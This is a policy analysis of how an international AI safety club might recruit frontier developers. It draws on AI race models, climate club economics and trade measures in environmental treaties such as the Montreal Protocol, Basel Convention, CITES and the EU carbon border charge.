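Members of a club would probably learn a good deal about one another's capabilities from joint tests and shared models. This could make a race either safer or more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, two states with different capabilities each choose a safety level between 0 and 1. The winner's safety level is the chance that it avoids a disaster, but more safety means less performance. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are each state's capability minus its safety level, the first state wins with probability

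*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

The number *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. When *m* is low, luck matters more and neither state gains much by cutting corners.

When states discover that they are far apart in capability, they compete less, because the leader can be careful with less risk of losing and the follower has little to gain from a gamble. They cut safety drastically if they discover that they are close. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, a leader that is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1, where η measures how much a state loses if its rival wins safely. If η is 0.9, a lead of 0.9 allows complete safety, but with a lead of 0.3, a leader that wins has only a one in three chance of avoiding disaster.

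Across all possible gaps, openness is safer than secrecy unless the race is very decisive. In one simulation, secrecy becomes safer when *m* reaches about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive in their final stages, when developers know which steps remain. A club that both narrowed the gap between rivals and revealed it could therefore do the most harm late in a race.

The two papers also interpret the nuclear treaty differently. One suggests that most states without nuclear weapons didn't race because everyone knew the gap was too wide to make it worthwhile. In the other, Stafford and Trager stress that the nuclear powers offered technology because several other states were close to a bomb. Trager co-wrote both papers, and the two explanations may apply to different countries. But if the same treaty can illustrate both a wide gap and a middling one, it only weakly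 supports either model.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

What the leader shares affects who is bound by the bargain. A leader can share benefits such as money, medicines or monitored use of a model, which leave the balance of power roughly as it was. It can also change that balance by sharing power, for example by giving others a model's weights or a veto over its release. The line between the two is blurred, since a large and irrevocable gift of money can also bring power.

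In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to share benefits: supplying resources for AI development, giving access to finished systems, and distributing some of the profits. They say that countries with frontier AI could make access depend on following safety protocols, which is the basic exchange in a safety club. They also warn that powerful countries could use benefits to coerce weaker ones, and that some kinds of sharing could intensify competition.

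Benefits may not satisfy a follower that fears what the leader will do after it wins. In Stafford and Trager's model, sharing stops once the leader reaches transformative AI, and the follower has no further moves. Suppose the leader in the worked case could promise that a follower that kept the deal would lose 3.5 instead of 4. Even a follower one step behind would then accept, but the leader would no longer need to keep its promise after winning.

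Giving followers shared control before the breakthrough could make the leader's promise more believable. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) warns that countries that cannot agree on how a jointly owned AI system should behave may build separate systems and race. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) proposes making joint control easier by designing systems that take account of the beliefs and values of several parties. Both papers set out research goals, and governments would still have to agree on how much say each party gets.

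Unlike most benefits, a share of control could also restrain the leader. Followers with a veto over release could require safety tests first, or block a model that failed them. A leader would lose far more by giving up that much control than by handing over its older technology, so it would probably agree only if it thought a follower had a serious chance of winning. Outside the United States, only China seems close enough to pose that threat.

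## What climate club models find about reluctant large emitters

Since the early 1990s, economists have modelled how to bring reluctant countries into climate agreements. The country they most need to recruit resembles a frontier developer because an agreement achieves little without it, membership would cost it a great deal, and nobody can order it to join. The models estimate how large a reward or penalty would persuade it to join, and how that depends on who else has joined.

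### What a country does on its own

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, and the harm spreads over the whole world. Economists call the total harm from one more tonne the social cost of carbon. Nordhaus writes it as γ and assumes, for simplicity, that a country with a share θ of world output suffers the same share of the harm. One more tonne therefore costs that country θγ.

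A country that looks only after itself keeps cutting emissions until avoiding the next tonne would cost more than θγ. Let μ be the fraction of its emissions that it cuts, and let the cost be αμ² for each dollar of output. If a dollar of output would otherwise produce σ tonnes, avoiding one more tonne costs 2αμ/σ, and the country stops where

2αμ/σ = θγ

The left side is also the carbon price (a tax or similar charge on each tonne) that would get the country's companies to make those cuts. A country acting alone therefore sets its carbon price at its share of world output, θ, times the global harm, γ. If the whole world acted as one country, θ would be 1 and the price would be γ, the efficient level.

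If the world consisted of ten equal countries and each tonne of emissions did $50 of harm, each country acting alone would charge $5 a tonne, a tenth of the efficient price. When countries differ in size, large ones charge more than small ones because they bear more of the harm from their own emissions. The average price, weighted by output, is then the harm per tonne times the sum of the countries' squared shares of world output. That sum is about 12 percent for the real world economy, so the average price would be roughly an eighth of the efficient one.

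### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Two countries can improve on this by each agreeing to charge the sum of their harms. Each new member raises the price that the group should charge, which widens the gap between that price and what any one member would choose alone. Leaving therefore becomes more tempting as the group grows, which makes it hard to keep adding members until everyone has joined.

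Hagen and Schneider's *Boon or Bane?* (2017), a draft of an article they published in 2021, includes a simple model that shows where the growth stops. In the model, each unit of emissions cut by any country is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. A country on its own cuts 1 unit. Each member of a coalition of *k* countries cuts *k* units, because each unit benefits *k* members. If one member leaves, it cuts only 1 unit, and the others reduce their cuts to *k* − 1 each.

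| Members | What a member loses by leaving | What it saves by leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Stay |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Indifferent |
| 4 | 6 | 7.5 | Leave |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | Leave |

A stable coalition has at most three members, however many countries there are, or at most two if countries that are indifferent about staying leave. With a limit of two, ten equal countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level. Nordhaus calls this the small coalition paradox, and *The potential of trade sanctions to overcome the small coalition paradox* (Sesmero and Evans, 2022) describes the research behind it as well established.

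Some large coalitions barely reduce emissions. In Hagen and Schneider's simulation of 15 regions with realistic trade, a coalition with 58 percent of world output could hold together without penalties if each tonne of emissions caused only $12.50 of harm, but it reduced global emissions by just 1 percent. At $50 a tonne, the coalition shrank to 32 percent of output and reduced emissions by 0.6 percent.

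Payments between members could help, as in the earlier example of four developers pooling their assets, but they can also break a coalition. Nordhaus gives the example of three countries that gain 300 by cooperating, where any two can decide how to divide it. If each starts with 100, two can switch to a deal that gives them 110 each and leaves the third with 80. The third can then offer one of the two 120, and the bargaining never settles. Nordhaus therefore leaves payments out of his own club. A safety club that wanted to compensate a leader would have to fix the amount in its founding rules and make it hard to change.

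### Adding a tariff

In Nordhaus's climate club, every member keeps its carbon price at or above an agreed minimum, and all members charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff on a model of 15 regions with 2011 data. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the carbon prices he tested.

One of his examples shows how the tariff works. The club's carbon price is $25, its tariff is 4 percent, and all the other high-income countries have joined. The United States then faces these annual gains and losses, in billions of dollars:

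| | Join | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Total without a tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| Effect of the tariff on trade | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total with the tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Without the tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion better off outside the club, but with it, the country is $44.1 billion better off inside. Most of the change comes from the tariff revenue it collects as a member on goods from the remaining outsiders. That revenue disappears as others join, so the last country to join would do so mainly to escape the tariff.

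The threat of a tariff is credible because club members gain from imposing it, at outsiders' expense. A large group of buyers can push down the price that foreign sellers receive by putting a small tax on imports. Many other penalties hurt those who impose them. For example, a safety club that withheld a safety discovery from outsiders would hurt its own members.

Small tariffs are enough when the club requires a low carbon price. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2 or 3 percent brings in all or nearly all regions. At $50, a 5 percent tariff still achieves more than 90 percent of the possible gain. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff leaves some regions outside, and with medium tariffs so few join that the world's average carbon price is lower than with the $50 club.

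The reason is that the cost of joining rises much faster than the penalty for staying out. If the global harm and the club's carbon price are both $25, a country that suffers 10 percent of the harm must raise its own carbon price from $2.50 to $25 to join. If both are $100, it must go from $10 to $100. That increase is four times as large, so under the cost formula above, joining costs sixteen times as much, net of the harm the country avoids by cutting its own emissions. The tariff costs the country the same amount in both cases.

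The countries that would have to change most are also the least likely to join. Canada joined in 88 percent of the 40 combinations with a tariff and the European Union in 83 percent, compared with 70 percent for the United States, 63 percent for China, 53 percent for India and 45 percent for South Africa. Joining costs more for economies that emit a lot of carbon per dollar of output, and a tariff does less harm to those that trade little.

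The large emitters would also disagree about the club's carbon price. If emissions caused $25 of global harm a tonne, China would prefer a price of $14, the United States $28 and the European Union $38. All three would rather have a weak club than none, so they would probably argue over how strict it should be.

### How a club grows from a few founders

Nordhaus designs the whole club first and then lets countries decide whether to join. Other researchers studied how a club might grow from a few founders if it offered a reward instead of threatening a penalty. They used an agent-based simulation, in which each actor follows its own decision rule and responds to what the others have done. Its 141 actors, counting the European Union as one, account for 98 percent of global emissions.

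In one climate club model, each member must spend 1 percent of its GDP on cutting emissions. If every country did so, the avoided damage would be worth 3 percent of world output. Founders are willing to join first, but they abandon the club if they end up worse off than they would be without it. Other countries join only if joining would leave them better off, assuming the other members stay the same.

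The reward is easier trade with other members. As a percentage of GDP, a member receives

*s* × ln(*g*)

where *g* is the other members' combined share of world output, in percent, and *s* sets the size of the reward. The benefit therefore grows as the club does, but more and more slowly. If *s* is 0.1, a club of the European Union and the United States gives each about 0.3 percent of GDP, which is close to estimates of what a transatlantic trade deal would be worth. If *s* is 0.25, the reward alone covers the dues once the other members produce 55 percent of world output. The researchers call that value very optimistic.

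The table shows who joins each group of founders.

| Founders | Small reward (*s* = 0.1) | Medium (0.2) | Large (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | China | China, India, Indonesia | Everyone |
| United States | China | China, India | Everyone |
| Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa | Nobody | Nobody | Everyone |
| The thirty most vulnerable countries | China | China | China |

The thirty countries most vulnerable to climate change have the strongest reason to want a club, but their economies are small, so access to their markets is worth little. China joins them anyway because it is a large emitter and fairly vulnerable, so part of what it spends on cutting emissions protects China itself. Even with China, the club's market is too small to attract anyone else.

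The European Union and the United States each offer a much bigger market. If the reward for joining is large, a few big countries join first, which makes membership worth more to the next group, and almost everyone else follows. This happens only when the reward is close to the dues. With a smaller, more realistic reward, a club founded by the European Union or the United States stops growing when it reaches China.

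The simulation also includes conditional pledges, in which members promise to cut their own emissions further if a particular country joins. Suppose India's entry would spare the existing members a certain amount of damage. They can spend up to that amount on extra cuts, and if those cuts would benefit India enough to make joining worthwhile, both India and the members gain.

Pledges alone do little. Without any trade reward, China joins the club founded by the European Union and the United States and the one founded by the vulnerable thirty, but no other country joins. Pledges combined with the small reward bring India or the United States into every club except one that China founds alone. With the medium reward, every club grows to cover about 80 percent of global emissions. With the large reward, even the vulnerable thirty's club grows to include the whole world. The extra cuts cost the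 founders between 0.1 and 1.2 percent of GDP.

These results assume that everyone believes the pledges and that all members keep the rules, and the researchers acknowledge that both assumptions are generous. When they added the effects of past military disputes, pledges between major emitters weakened most, mainly because China has been in disputes with both the United States and India.

### Strict rules or many members

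*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) compares a climate club with a milder policy, the carbon border tax, which charges imports for the carbon emitted in making them. The paper's model covers 19 countries and regions and 18 industries, and uses a figure of $156 a tonne for the global harm from emissions.

If each country sets the carbon tax that suits it best, global emissions fall by 5.4 percent, compared with 41 percent under full cooperation. Adding the best possible border taxes to these carbon taxes increases the reduction to only 6.6 percent, which closes 3.4 percent of the gap.

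Border taxes achieve so little for three reasons. They charge each foreign company according to the average emissions of its industry in its country, so a company gains nothing by cutting its own emissions below that average. They also don't cover emissions from activities that aren't traded across borders, such as most transport. And by reducing demand for fuel, they lower its price, so countries with no carbon tax burn more.

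A climate club uses tariffs to change foreign governments' domestic policies. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour look for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join one. In their model, members trade freely with each other and charge outsiders the tariffs that benefit members most, typically about 17 percent. Outsiders retaliate with their own tariffs.

| Founders | Highest carbon price with everyone in | Reduction in global emissions |
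|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 | 13.4% |
| European Union and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| European Union, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

The club with three founders achieves about two thirds of what full cooperation would. It grows large because each country that joins gives others more reason to join, as in the agent-based simulation. When the European Union and the United States start the club at $53, close trading partners such as Canada and Turkey join in the first round, Japan in the fourth and China in the fifth. Australia and India join in the sixth and last round, when almost all their trading partners are members.

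The gain from having China as a founder depends partly on the assumption that founders face an easier test than countries that join later. Later members must prefer membership to leaving, while founders only have to end up better off than they are today, even if they might do better still by leaving while the others kept the club going. The model therefore shows how much a club could achieve if China were willing to start it, but doesn't explain what would make China willing.

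In all these models, a higher carbon price cuts each member's emissions more but drives some members away. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour choose the strictest rule that keeps everyone in, which suits a club that wants to avoid a lasting trade war. Bourany (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, instead looks for the combination of members, carbon tax and tariff that would be best for the world, and concludes that the club should leave some countries out.

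The best club in Bourany's model has a carbon tax of about $110 a tonne and a 50 percent tariff. It includes nearly every country, but Russia, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Nigeria stay outside. If no country could free-ride, the best tax would be about $130. Lowering it to $110 keeps in several countries in South Asia and elsewhere that would otherwise leave, and the club still achieves roughly 90 percent of the possible welfare gain.

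No tariff would bring the four fossil fuel producers into the club at that tax. At most, a tariff ends a country's trade with members in the goods it covers. Bourany's main club exempts oil and gas, so a country that sells little else can withstand that. In a test with a 500 percent tariff, Japan, China and several European countries lost more than 5 percent of their consumption, while Russia and the Middle Eastern producers lost less. Russia also gains more from escaping the carbon tax, close to 4 percent, compared with about 1.5 percent for Europe.

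The club could admit Russia by cutting its carbon tax from $110 to around $50, but the lower tax would apply to every member, and global emissions would rise. Raising the tax to $155 would also be a mistake. Many more countries would leave, and the smaller group that remained would bear the cost of cutting emissions by about as much as the $110 club. The welfare gain would fall from 6 percent to 4.8 percent.

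Adding a tariff of 30 to 40 percent on the holdouts' oil and gas works better. In Bourany's model, all four then do better by joining, even at the higher carbon tax. They can bear losing their sales of other goods to the club, but not losing much of their energy income.

### When outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumes that a change in trade law would prohibit outsiders from retaliating against the club's tariff with their own. Hagen and Schneider drop that assumption. In their simple model, each country in a trade war gains a little from the tariffs it charges but loses more from those it faces, so it wants to be in a trade war with as few other countries as possible.

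Suppose there are *N* equal countries and *k* of them, including yours, are in the club. If your country stays, it is in a trade war with the *N* − *k* outsiders. If it leaves, it is in a trade war with the *k* − 1 remaining members. Tariffs therefore encourage it to stay only if *N* − *k* is smaller than *k* − 1, which means that

*k* > (*N* + 1)/2

In a model with 15 countries, tariffs make a climate club more stable if it has nine or more members, make no difference if it has eight, and make it less stable if it has fewer. Members of a club that small are in a trade war with most of the world, which they can end by leaving.

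The draft's simulation of real economies of different sizes gives a similar result. With retaliation, the smallest club that members would not leave has well over half of world output. Europe and the United States together have about 48 percent in these data, so they would need more members before tariffs could help. Having no club is also stable in every case, because any country that started one alone would lose money. With a 2 percent tariff and a global harm of $25 a tonne, the loss would be roughly $10 billion for the United States and $30 billion for China.

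In most of the simulated cases, a small coalition that was stable without tariffs would collapse if it introduced them. The published version keeps the main conclusion. Hagen and Schneider's summary of it, *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, adds that a club can't use trade sanctions successfully unless both Europe and the United States are members. They state their advice most directly in the title of a 2022 article, *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions*.

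This seems to conflict with Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, in which outsiders also retaliate but the club can grow from the European Union alone. Both models find that a club of all countries can be stable, so they differ mainly on how a club could reach that size. The most likely explanation is that Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's founders stay in the club while it is small and judge the result only once every country has joined. In Hagen and Schneider's model, any member can leave at any stage. A club that starts small therefore needs founders that will accept losses for a while as it grows.

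Retaliation can strengthen a large club. In Bourany's model, if outsiders retaliate with tariffs a tenth as high as the club's, the best carbon tax falls below $100. If they match the club's tariffs, the club can threaten 100 percent tariffs and bring in every country with a carbon tax of about $130. Nobody then pays the tariffs, because no country is left outside the club. That outcome depends on every government believing the threat and calculating its losses correctly.

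### What carries over to AI

A club's power to recruit depends heavily on what its founders control. A group of AI followers resembles the thirty vulnerable countries. Its members have good reason to want safety rules but little that a frontier developer needs. Judging by the models, such a group should look for one large member that would benefit from the rules anyway, as China does in the simulation. That member would add more to what the club can offer than many more followers could.

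Snowball growth is harder to reproduce with a pool of AI models. Each country that joins a trade club adds a new market, but a tenth follower whose general models are much like the other nine's adds almost nothing, so the pool improves very little until a leader joins. The club might recruit most of the followers but not the leaders it was meant to reach. A pool of specialised data would work more like a trade club, since each new member could bring records that nobody else holds.

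The models also don't compare penalties and rewards evenly, because the penalty is paired with much lower dues. In Nordhaus's example, the tariff makes a difference of $52 billion a year to the United States, or about a third of one percent of its output. The small reward in the agent-based simulation is about the same size. The tariff succeeds partly because the dues are so low. A $25 carbon price costs the United States less than a tenth of one percent of its output, while members in the simulation pay a full percent.

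Penalties still have the advantage of reaching actors that want nothing from the club, since a frontier developer with no use for the shared models and data may depend on members for customers or supplies. Bourany's results for fossil fuel producers suggest that the choice of target matters as much as the size of the penalty.

Conditional pledges may suit AI even better than climate. A country gains only cleaner air and a safer climate when another country cuts its emissions, but a developer gains both safety and relief from competition when a rival agrees to slow down. An offer to adopt stricter rules if the rival does the same could therefore benefit both greatly. Compliance is harder to check in AI, however, because much of what a developer does happens in private, whereas governments can read each other's carbon taxes in published laws. None of the five models includes members that cheat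 in secret, so their results overstate how well a club would work if it could not check what its members were doing.

There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than countries. A coalition of three is close to useless among nearly 200 countries, but it could include the three companies that make the strongest public AI models. In the simple model, three equal members can just hold together without any penalty, but each is exactly indifferent between staying and leaving. The model also includes no reward for getting ahead of the others. A developer that left while its two rivals held back could take their customers and extend its lead, and even a small gain of this kind would break the coalition.

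As a climate club grows, staying outside becomes less attractive because outsiders lose more of their trade. Racing among AI developers could also reverse this effect. As more developers join a safety club and proceed carefully, one that stays outside faces fewer serious rivals and can more easily finish first. To offset this, the penalty for staying out would have to grow faster than the advantage.

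A climate club can also succeed without a few large emitters. Climate damage depends on total emissions, so Bourany's club achieves most of the possible gain without Russia or Saudi Arabia. If the main danger from AI is one very harmful system, a single developer outside the club could cause most of the harm the members were trying to prevent. Nordhaus did not model disasters of this kind, but he notes that a catastrophic threshold could make coalitions unstable, because several groups of countries could keep the world below it and each country would prefer a group that left the work to others.

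## What trade-backed environmental agreements achieved

No group of countries has yet charged outsiders the uniform tariff that Nordhaus proposed. But governments have restricted trade through environmental treaties since the 1970s, which gives some evidence of how reluctant countries respond. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which members restrict trade with outsiders that don't meet the treaty's requirements. This may bring in many countries that had little reason to refuse anyway. The open question for a safety club is whether it can also bring in the country or company best able to stay out.

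### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed on a treaty to limit them. Rich countries first promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, then agreed at later meetings to phase them out by 1996. Every country now belongs to the treaty, which Rabe (2026) calls the "gold standard" of global environmental governance.

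Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) restricts members' trade with outsiders in three ways:

- Since January 1990, members may not import CFCs from outsiders.
- Since January 1993, they may not export CFCs to outsiders.
- They must also ban imports of products on an agreed list, such as refrigerators that contain CFCs.

Members considered going further and banning goods made with CFCs, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that experts found such a ban impracticable, so members never adopted it.

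Two exceptions would suit a safety club well. A country that hasn't joined can escape the trade bans by proving that it follows the limits, so the penalty depends on its conduct rather than its membership. Members also promise to discourage exports of technology for making CFCs, but they exempt technology for recycling CFCs or developing alternatives so that outsiders can still protect the ozone layer.

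The treaty gave developing countries that used little of these chemicals ten extra years to comply. In London in 1990, members also agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. A committee with equal numbers of rich and developing countries runs the fund, and any vote needs a majority of each group to pass. By July 2007 the fund had received $2.27 billion.

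Overheid.nl's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* lists the date each country joined. The table shows some of these dates beside the main changes to the rules.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1988 | Mexico joins, the first country to do so |
| April 1988 | The United States joins |
| September to December 1988 | Japan, the Soviet Union and the European Community join |
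| January 1990 | The ban on imports from outsiders begins |
| March 1990 | Brazil joins |
| June 1990 | Members agree to create the fund |
| June 1991 | China joins |
| February 1992 | South Korea joins |
| June 1992 | India joins |
| January 1993 | The ban on exports to outsiders begins |

Barrett believes the trade bans secured participation. Members had good reason to carry out the threatened bans, because otherwise factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and kept making CFCs. Barrett says the threat was so credible that members never had to act on it.

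But the leading producers joined more than a year before the first ban began. They also made their own CFCs, so they had little reason to fear losing access to them.

### Why DuPont changed sides

The American company DuPont, which had almost a quarter of the world's capacity for making CFCs, resisted regulation for a decade before coming out in favour of international limits in September 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain the change largely by its business situation. American consumers and regulators had turned against CFCs in spray cans during the 1970s, and US producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market as a result. For more than ten years afterwards, these producers could not raise prices faster than inflation.

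DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs. They were hard to make, so only a few large companies would compete to supply them. But customers wouldn't pay that much while CFCs remained available, and only governments could take CFCs off the market. The company also expected strict American regulation whatever happened abroad. A treaty would restrict its European competitors too, and DuPont's support depended on assurances that the terms would not favour those competitors.

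The substitutes were not ready to sell. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont identified one of the most important, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. However, DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, finds that the company stopped researching substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when negotiations were under way. These accounts are compatible because a company can know that a chemical might work long before it can sell it for use in millions of air conditioners.

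*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tested whether companies had been hiding finished substitutes. The study compared the number of US patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes with the number on other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Few patents mentioned the substitutes before 1987. The agreement then increased that number by about 400 percent, or 135 percent by a more cautious method. The rise was gradual, over several years, whereas patents would probably have jumped suddenly if companies had been waiting for a treaty to reveal finished work.

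DuPont supported the treaty because it expected to profit from substitutes it had yet to develop. It was only partly right. Electronics companies switched to cleaning methods that used none of DuPont's chemicals, and Congress taxed the company's windfall profits from the remaining CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

The trade bans may also have mattered to DuPont as protection from competitors outside the treaty. Brack reports that negotiators later disagreed about whether the bans were mainly meant to get countries to join or to stop the industry from moving to countries that hadn't. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on substitutes would value that protection, since cheap CFCs from outsiders could have undercut it. The bans could therefore have made the leading producers more willing to accept limits, even if those producers never felt threatened by the bans.

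A frontier developer might likewise value an assurance that less careful rivals could not take its customers more than any shared models or data. But DuPont also had a new product to sell, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a developer that agreed to delay its best model.

### Countries that needed CFCs and countries that made them

The threat probably had the most effect on countries that used CFCs but did not make them. Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia all joined in 1989, before the import ban began. Nine countries joined in 1991, 21 in 1992 and 31 in 1993, not counting states that inherited their membership from a predecessor. The largest group therefore joined around the start of the export ban, but members also made the fund permanent in late 1992, which gave poorer countries another reason to join.

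South Korea is more likely to have joined because of the trade threat. It exported large numbers of cars and household appliances, and it joined when members were preparing to ban products that contained CFCs. According to Dugoua, Wagner argues in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (2016), a study of the timing of ratifications, that the trade measures promoted full participation. More recently, Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman found that countries opening up to trade ratified the treaty's later amendments faster. This is weaker evidence because countries that like trade agreements may also like other agreements.

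China and India were the developing countries best able to stay out because they could make their own CFCs, and they might have supplied other outsiders too. Forecasters at the time expected the two to account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008. DeSombre concludes that the trade bans were not enough to bring them in but that the fund was. Both joined only after members had agreed to create the fund, which supports this conclusion. DeSombre also credits the fund with bringing in Brazil in 1992, but Brazil had joined in March 1990, three months before that agreement.

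Paying these countries created problems. They could increase production during their ten-year delay, knowing that the fund would later help pay for the switch. China once applied for money to convert a plant that made halons, ozone-destroying gases used in fire extinguishers, while building other halon plants. The fund's committee then stopped such payments. By 1999 China made about 90 percent of the world's halons, and Malaysia was warning that it would delay its phase-out of CFCs unless it got more money.

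The different deadlines also encouraged smuggling. DeSombre reports that among goods smuggled through some American ports, CFCs were second only to narcotics in value. Even so, developing countries had almost entirely phased out CFCs by 2010. The fund was expensive and some countries exploited it, but it attracted the two producers that the trade bans had not.

### The Basel Convention

The Basel Convention, which took effect in 1992, aims to stop countries from dumping hazardous waste on others that can't handle it safely. The treaty text reprinted in *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* requires an exporting country to notify the receiving country in writing about a planned shipment. The exporting country must then wait for the receiving country's consent. Members may not trade hazardous waste with non-members except under separate agreements.

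About 190 countries and other parties have joined the convention, but the United States has not. It signed in 1990, and the Senate approved the convention in 1992, but Congress never passed the laws needed to carry it out.

The United States has lost little by staying out, because Article 11 allows these separate agreements as long as they protect the environment about as well as the convention does. American companies can ship hazardous waste to other rich countries under an agreement among members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The United States also has agreements with Canada and Mexico, the two countries that receive most of its hazardous waste exports.

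In 2021 the convention extended its controls to most mixed and dirty plastic waste. The United States is outside the convention and had no separate agreements with most poorer countries, so this should have ended much of its plastic waste trade with them. But shipments continued, because American law gave the government little power to stop them and many importing countries did not turn them away. In July 2025 Malaysia began refusing plastic waste from countries outside the convention.

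The convention is a weak test of what a strict trade ban could do, because the United States never faced one. American politics would also have made joining difficult under any rules. But the exception shows how members can weaken a penalty for their own convenience. Canada, Mexico and the European countries all wanted to keep trading with the United States. Members of a safety club who depended on American models or chips would face the same pressure to allow separate deals.

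### CITES

CITES, the 1973 Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, controls trade in tens of thousands of animal and plant species through permits. Non-members may still trade with members if they provide comparable documents, so the convention doesn't punish countries much for staying out. It puts more pressure on members that break the rules.

A committee of member governments can recommend that all members suspend trade in protected species with a country. It can do this if the country has no adequate wildlife law, has failed to report its trade for several years or is exporting more of a species than the wild population can sustain. A suspension can cover a single species or every species the convention lists, and the committee lifts it when the country has dealt with the problem.

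The legal scholars Rosalind Reeve and Peter Sand have studied these suspensions and think they generally work, in that most governments then pass the missing law or file the missing reports. Thailand, for example, adopted a new wildlife law in 1992, the year after the committee recommended a suspension. Italy, a rich country, also tightened its controls after a suspension in 1992.

A government can get a trade suspension lifted without solving the problem that prompted it. In March 2023 the CITES secretariat told all members to suspend commercial trade in protected species with Mexico, which had done too little to stop the illegal fishing that drowns the vaquita, a small porpoise. Mexico submitted a better plan, and the suspension ended within three weeks. Only about ten vaquitas were left at the time, and the species is still close to extinction.

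Powerful countries have received gentler treatment. In 1993 the United States formally accused both China and Taiwan of undermining CITES through their trade in rhino horn and tiger parts. The following year it banned wildlife imports from Taiwan alone. The US government said that China had made more progress, but a dispute with China would also have cost much more.

Japan is the best example of a large economy that changed course. In October 2018 the CITES committee found that Japan was breaking the rules by selling meat from sei whales caught on the high seas, and gave it a few months to act or risk a suspension. Japan stopped hunting sei whales there. It also left the international whaling commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, where CITES does not control the catch. The threat probably helped, although the industry was small and already losing money.

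### Climate clubs in practice

Real climate clubs are very different from the ones in economic models. In *Climate club politics*, Unger reviewed 136 publications and found that most analyse hypothetical clubs. The real ones mostly share knowledge, train officials and draw attention to neglected problems. Many resemble "discussion clubs", and none uses tariffs.

Climate alliances tend to attract countries that have little to change. Most members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance, which promotes an end to coal power, either used no coal when they joined or had nearly phased it out. About 160 countries have signed the Global Methane Pledge, which aims to cut methane emissions by 30 percent by 2030. Four years after it began, few signatories had concrete plans, and even fewer had made verifiable cuts. A review that Unger cites found that specific or numerical goals were rare among 93 climate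 alliances.

The best-known example is the Climate Club, which the G7 group of rich democracies started in 2022 at Germany's urging. It took its name from Nordhaus's proposal, but its members impose no penalty tariff on outsiders and don't have to charge a minimum carbon price. They discuss how to cut emissions from industries such as steel and cement, compare policies and help poorer countries find technical support. Germany recruited widely, especially in the global South, and the club now has 46 members. Its low demands probably made that growth possible.

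Clubs that pool research money have also struggled. The members of Mission Innovation, a group of governments founded in 2015, pledged to double their spending on clean-energy research in five years. Aldy, Wagner and Werker report in *Climate Clubs and Next-Generation Technologies* that spending rose by 38 percent. That is substantial, though some of the increase might have happened anyway, and the group had no means of making members keep their promise.

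### The EU carbon border charge

The European Union has come closest to putting a price on other countries' emissions. Its carbon border charge applies to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have had to report the emissions from making these goods since October 2023, and have owed the charge since January 2026. It is roughly what a European producer would pay for the same emissions, less any carbon price already paid in the country of origin.

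That deduction gives other governments a reason to introduce a carbon price, since they can then collect money that would otherwise go to Europe. Several moved in that direction before the paying phase began:

- Turkey, which sells much of its steel and cement to Europe, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for a carbon market.
- China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025.
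- Brazil passed a law to create a carbon market in December 2024.
- India has been setting up a trading scheme for its heavy industries.

The European charge was clearly a concern in Turkey. Its effect in China is harder to judge, because China had planned for years to expand its market and still gives companies most of their permits for free.

Other countries have tried to avoid or weaken the EU's carbon border charge. Britain is negotiating to link its carbon market to Europe's, which would exempt its exporters. India has pressed for special treatment and threatened to retaliate. Russia filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2025. The United States still has no national carbon price. Instead, in a trade deal of August 2025, the EU promised Washington "additional flexibilities" in applying the charge to American companies.

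It is too early to judge the charge by its first year. The EU is phasing it in until 2034, and importers won't start buying certificates for their 2026 emissions until February 2027. Mavroidis and Tarr, in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, expect the charge to reduce the advantage of carbon-intensive imports but not to make other countries cut their emissions much. They are promoting a club with stronger penalties, so they have a reason to stress the charge's limits, but Farrokhi and Lashkaripour found the same weakness when they modelled border taxes.

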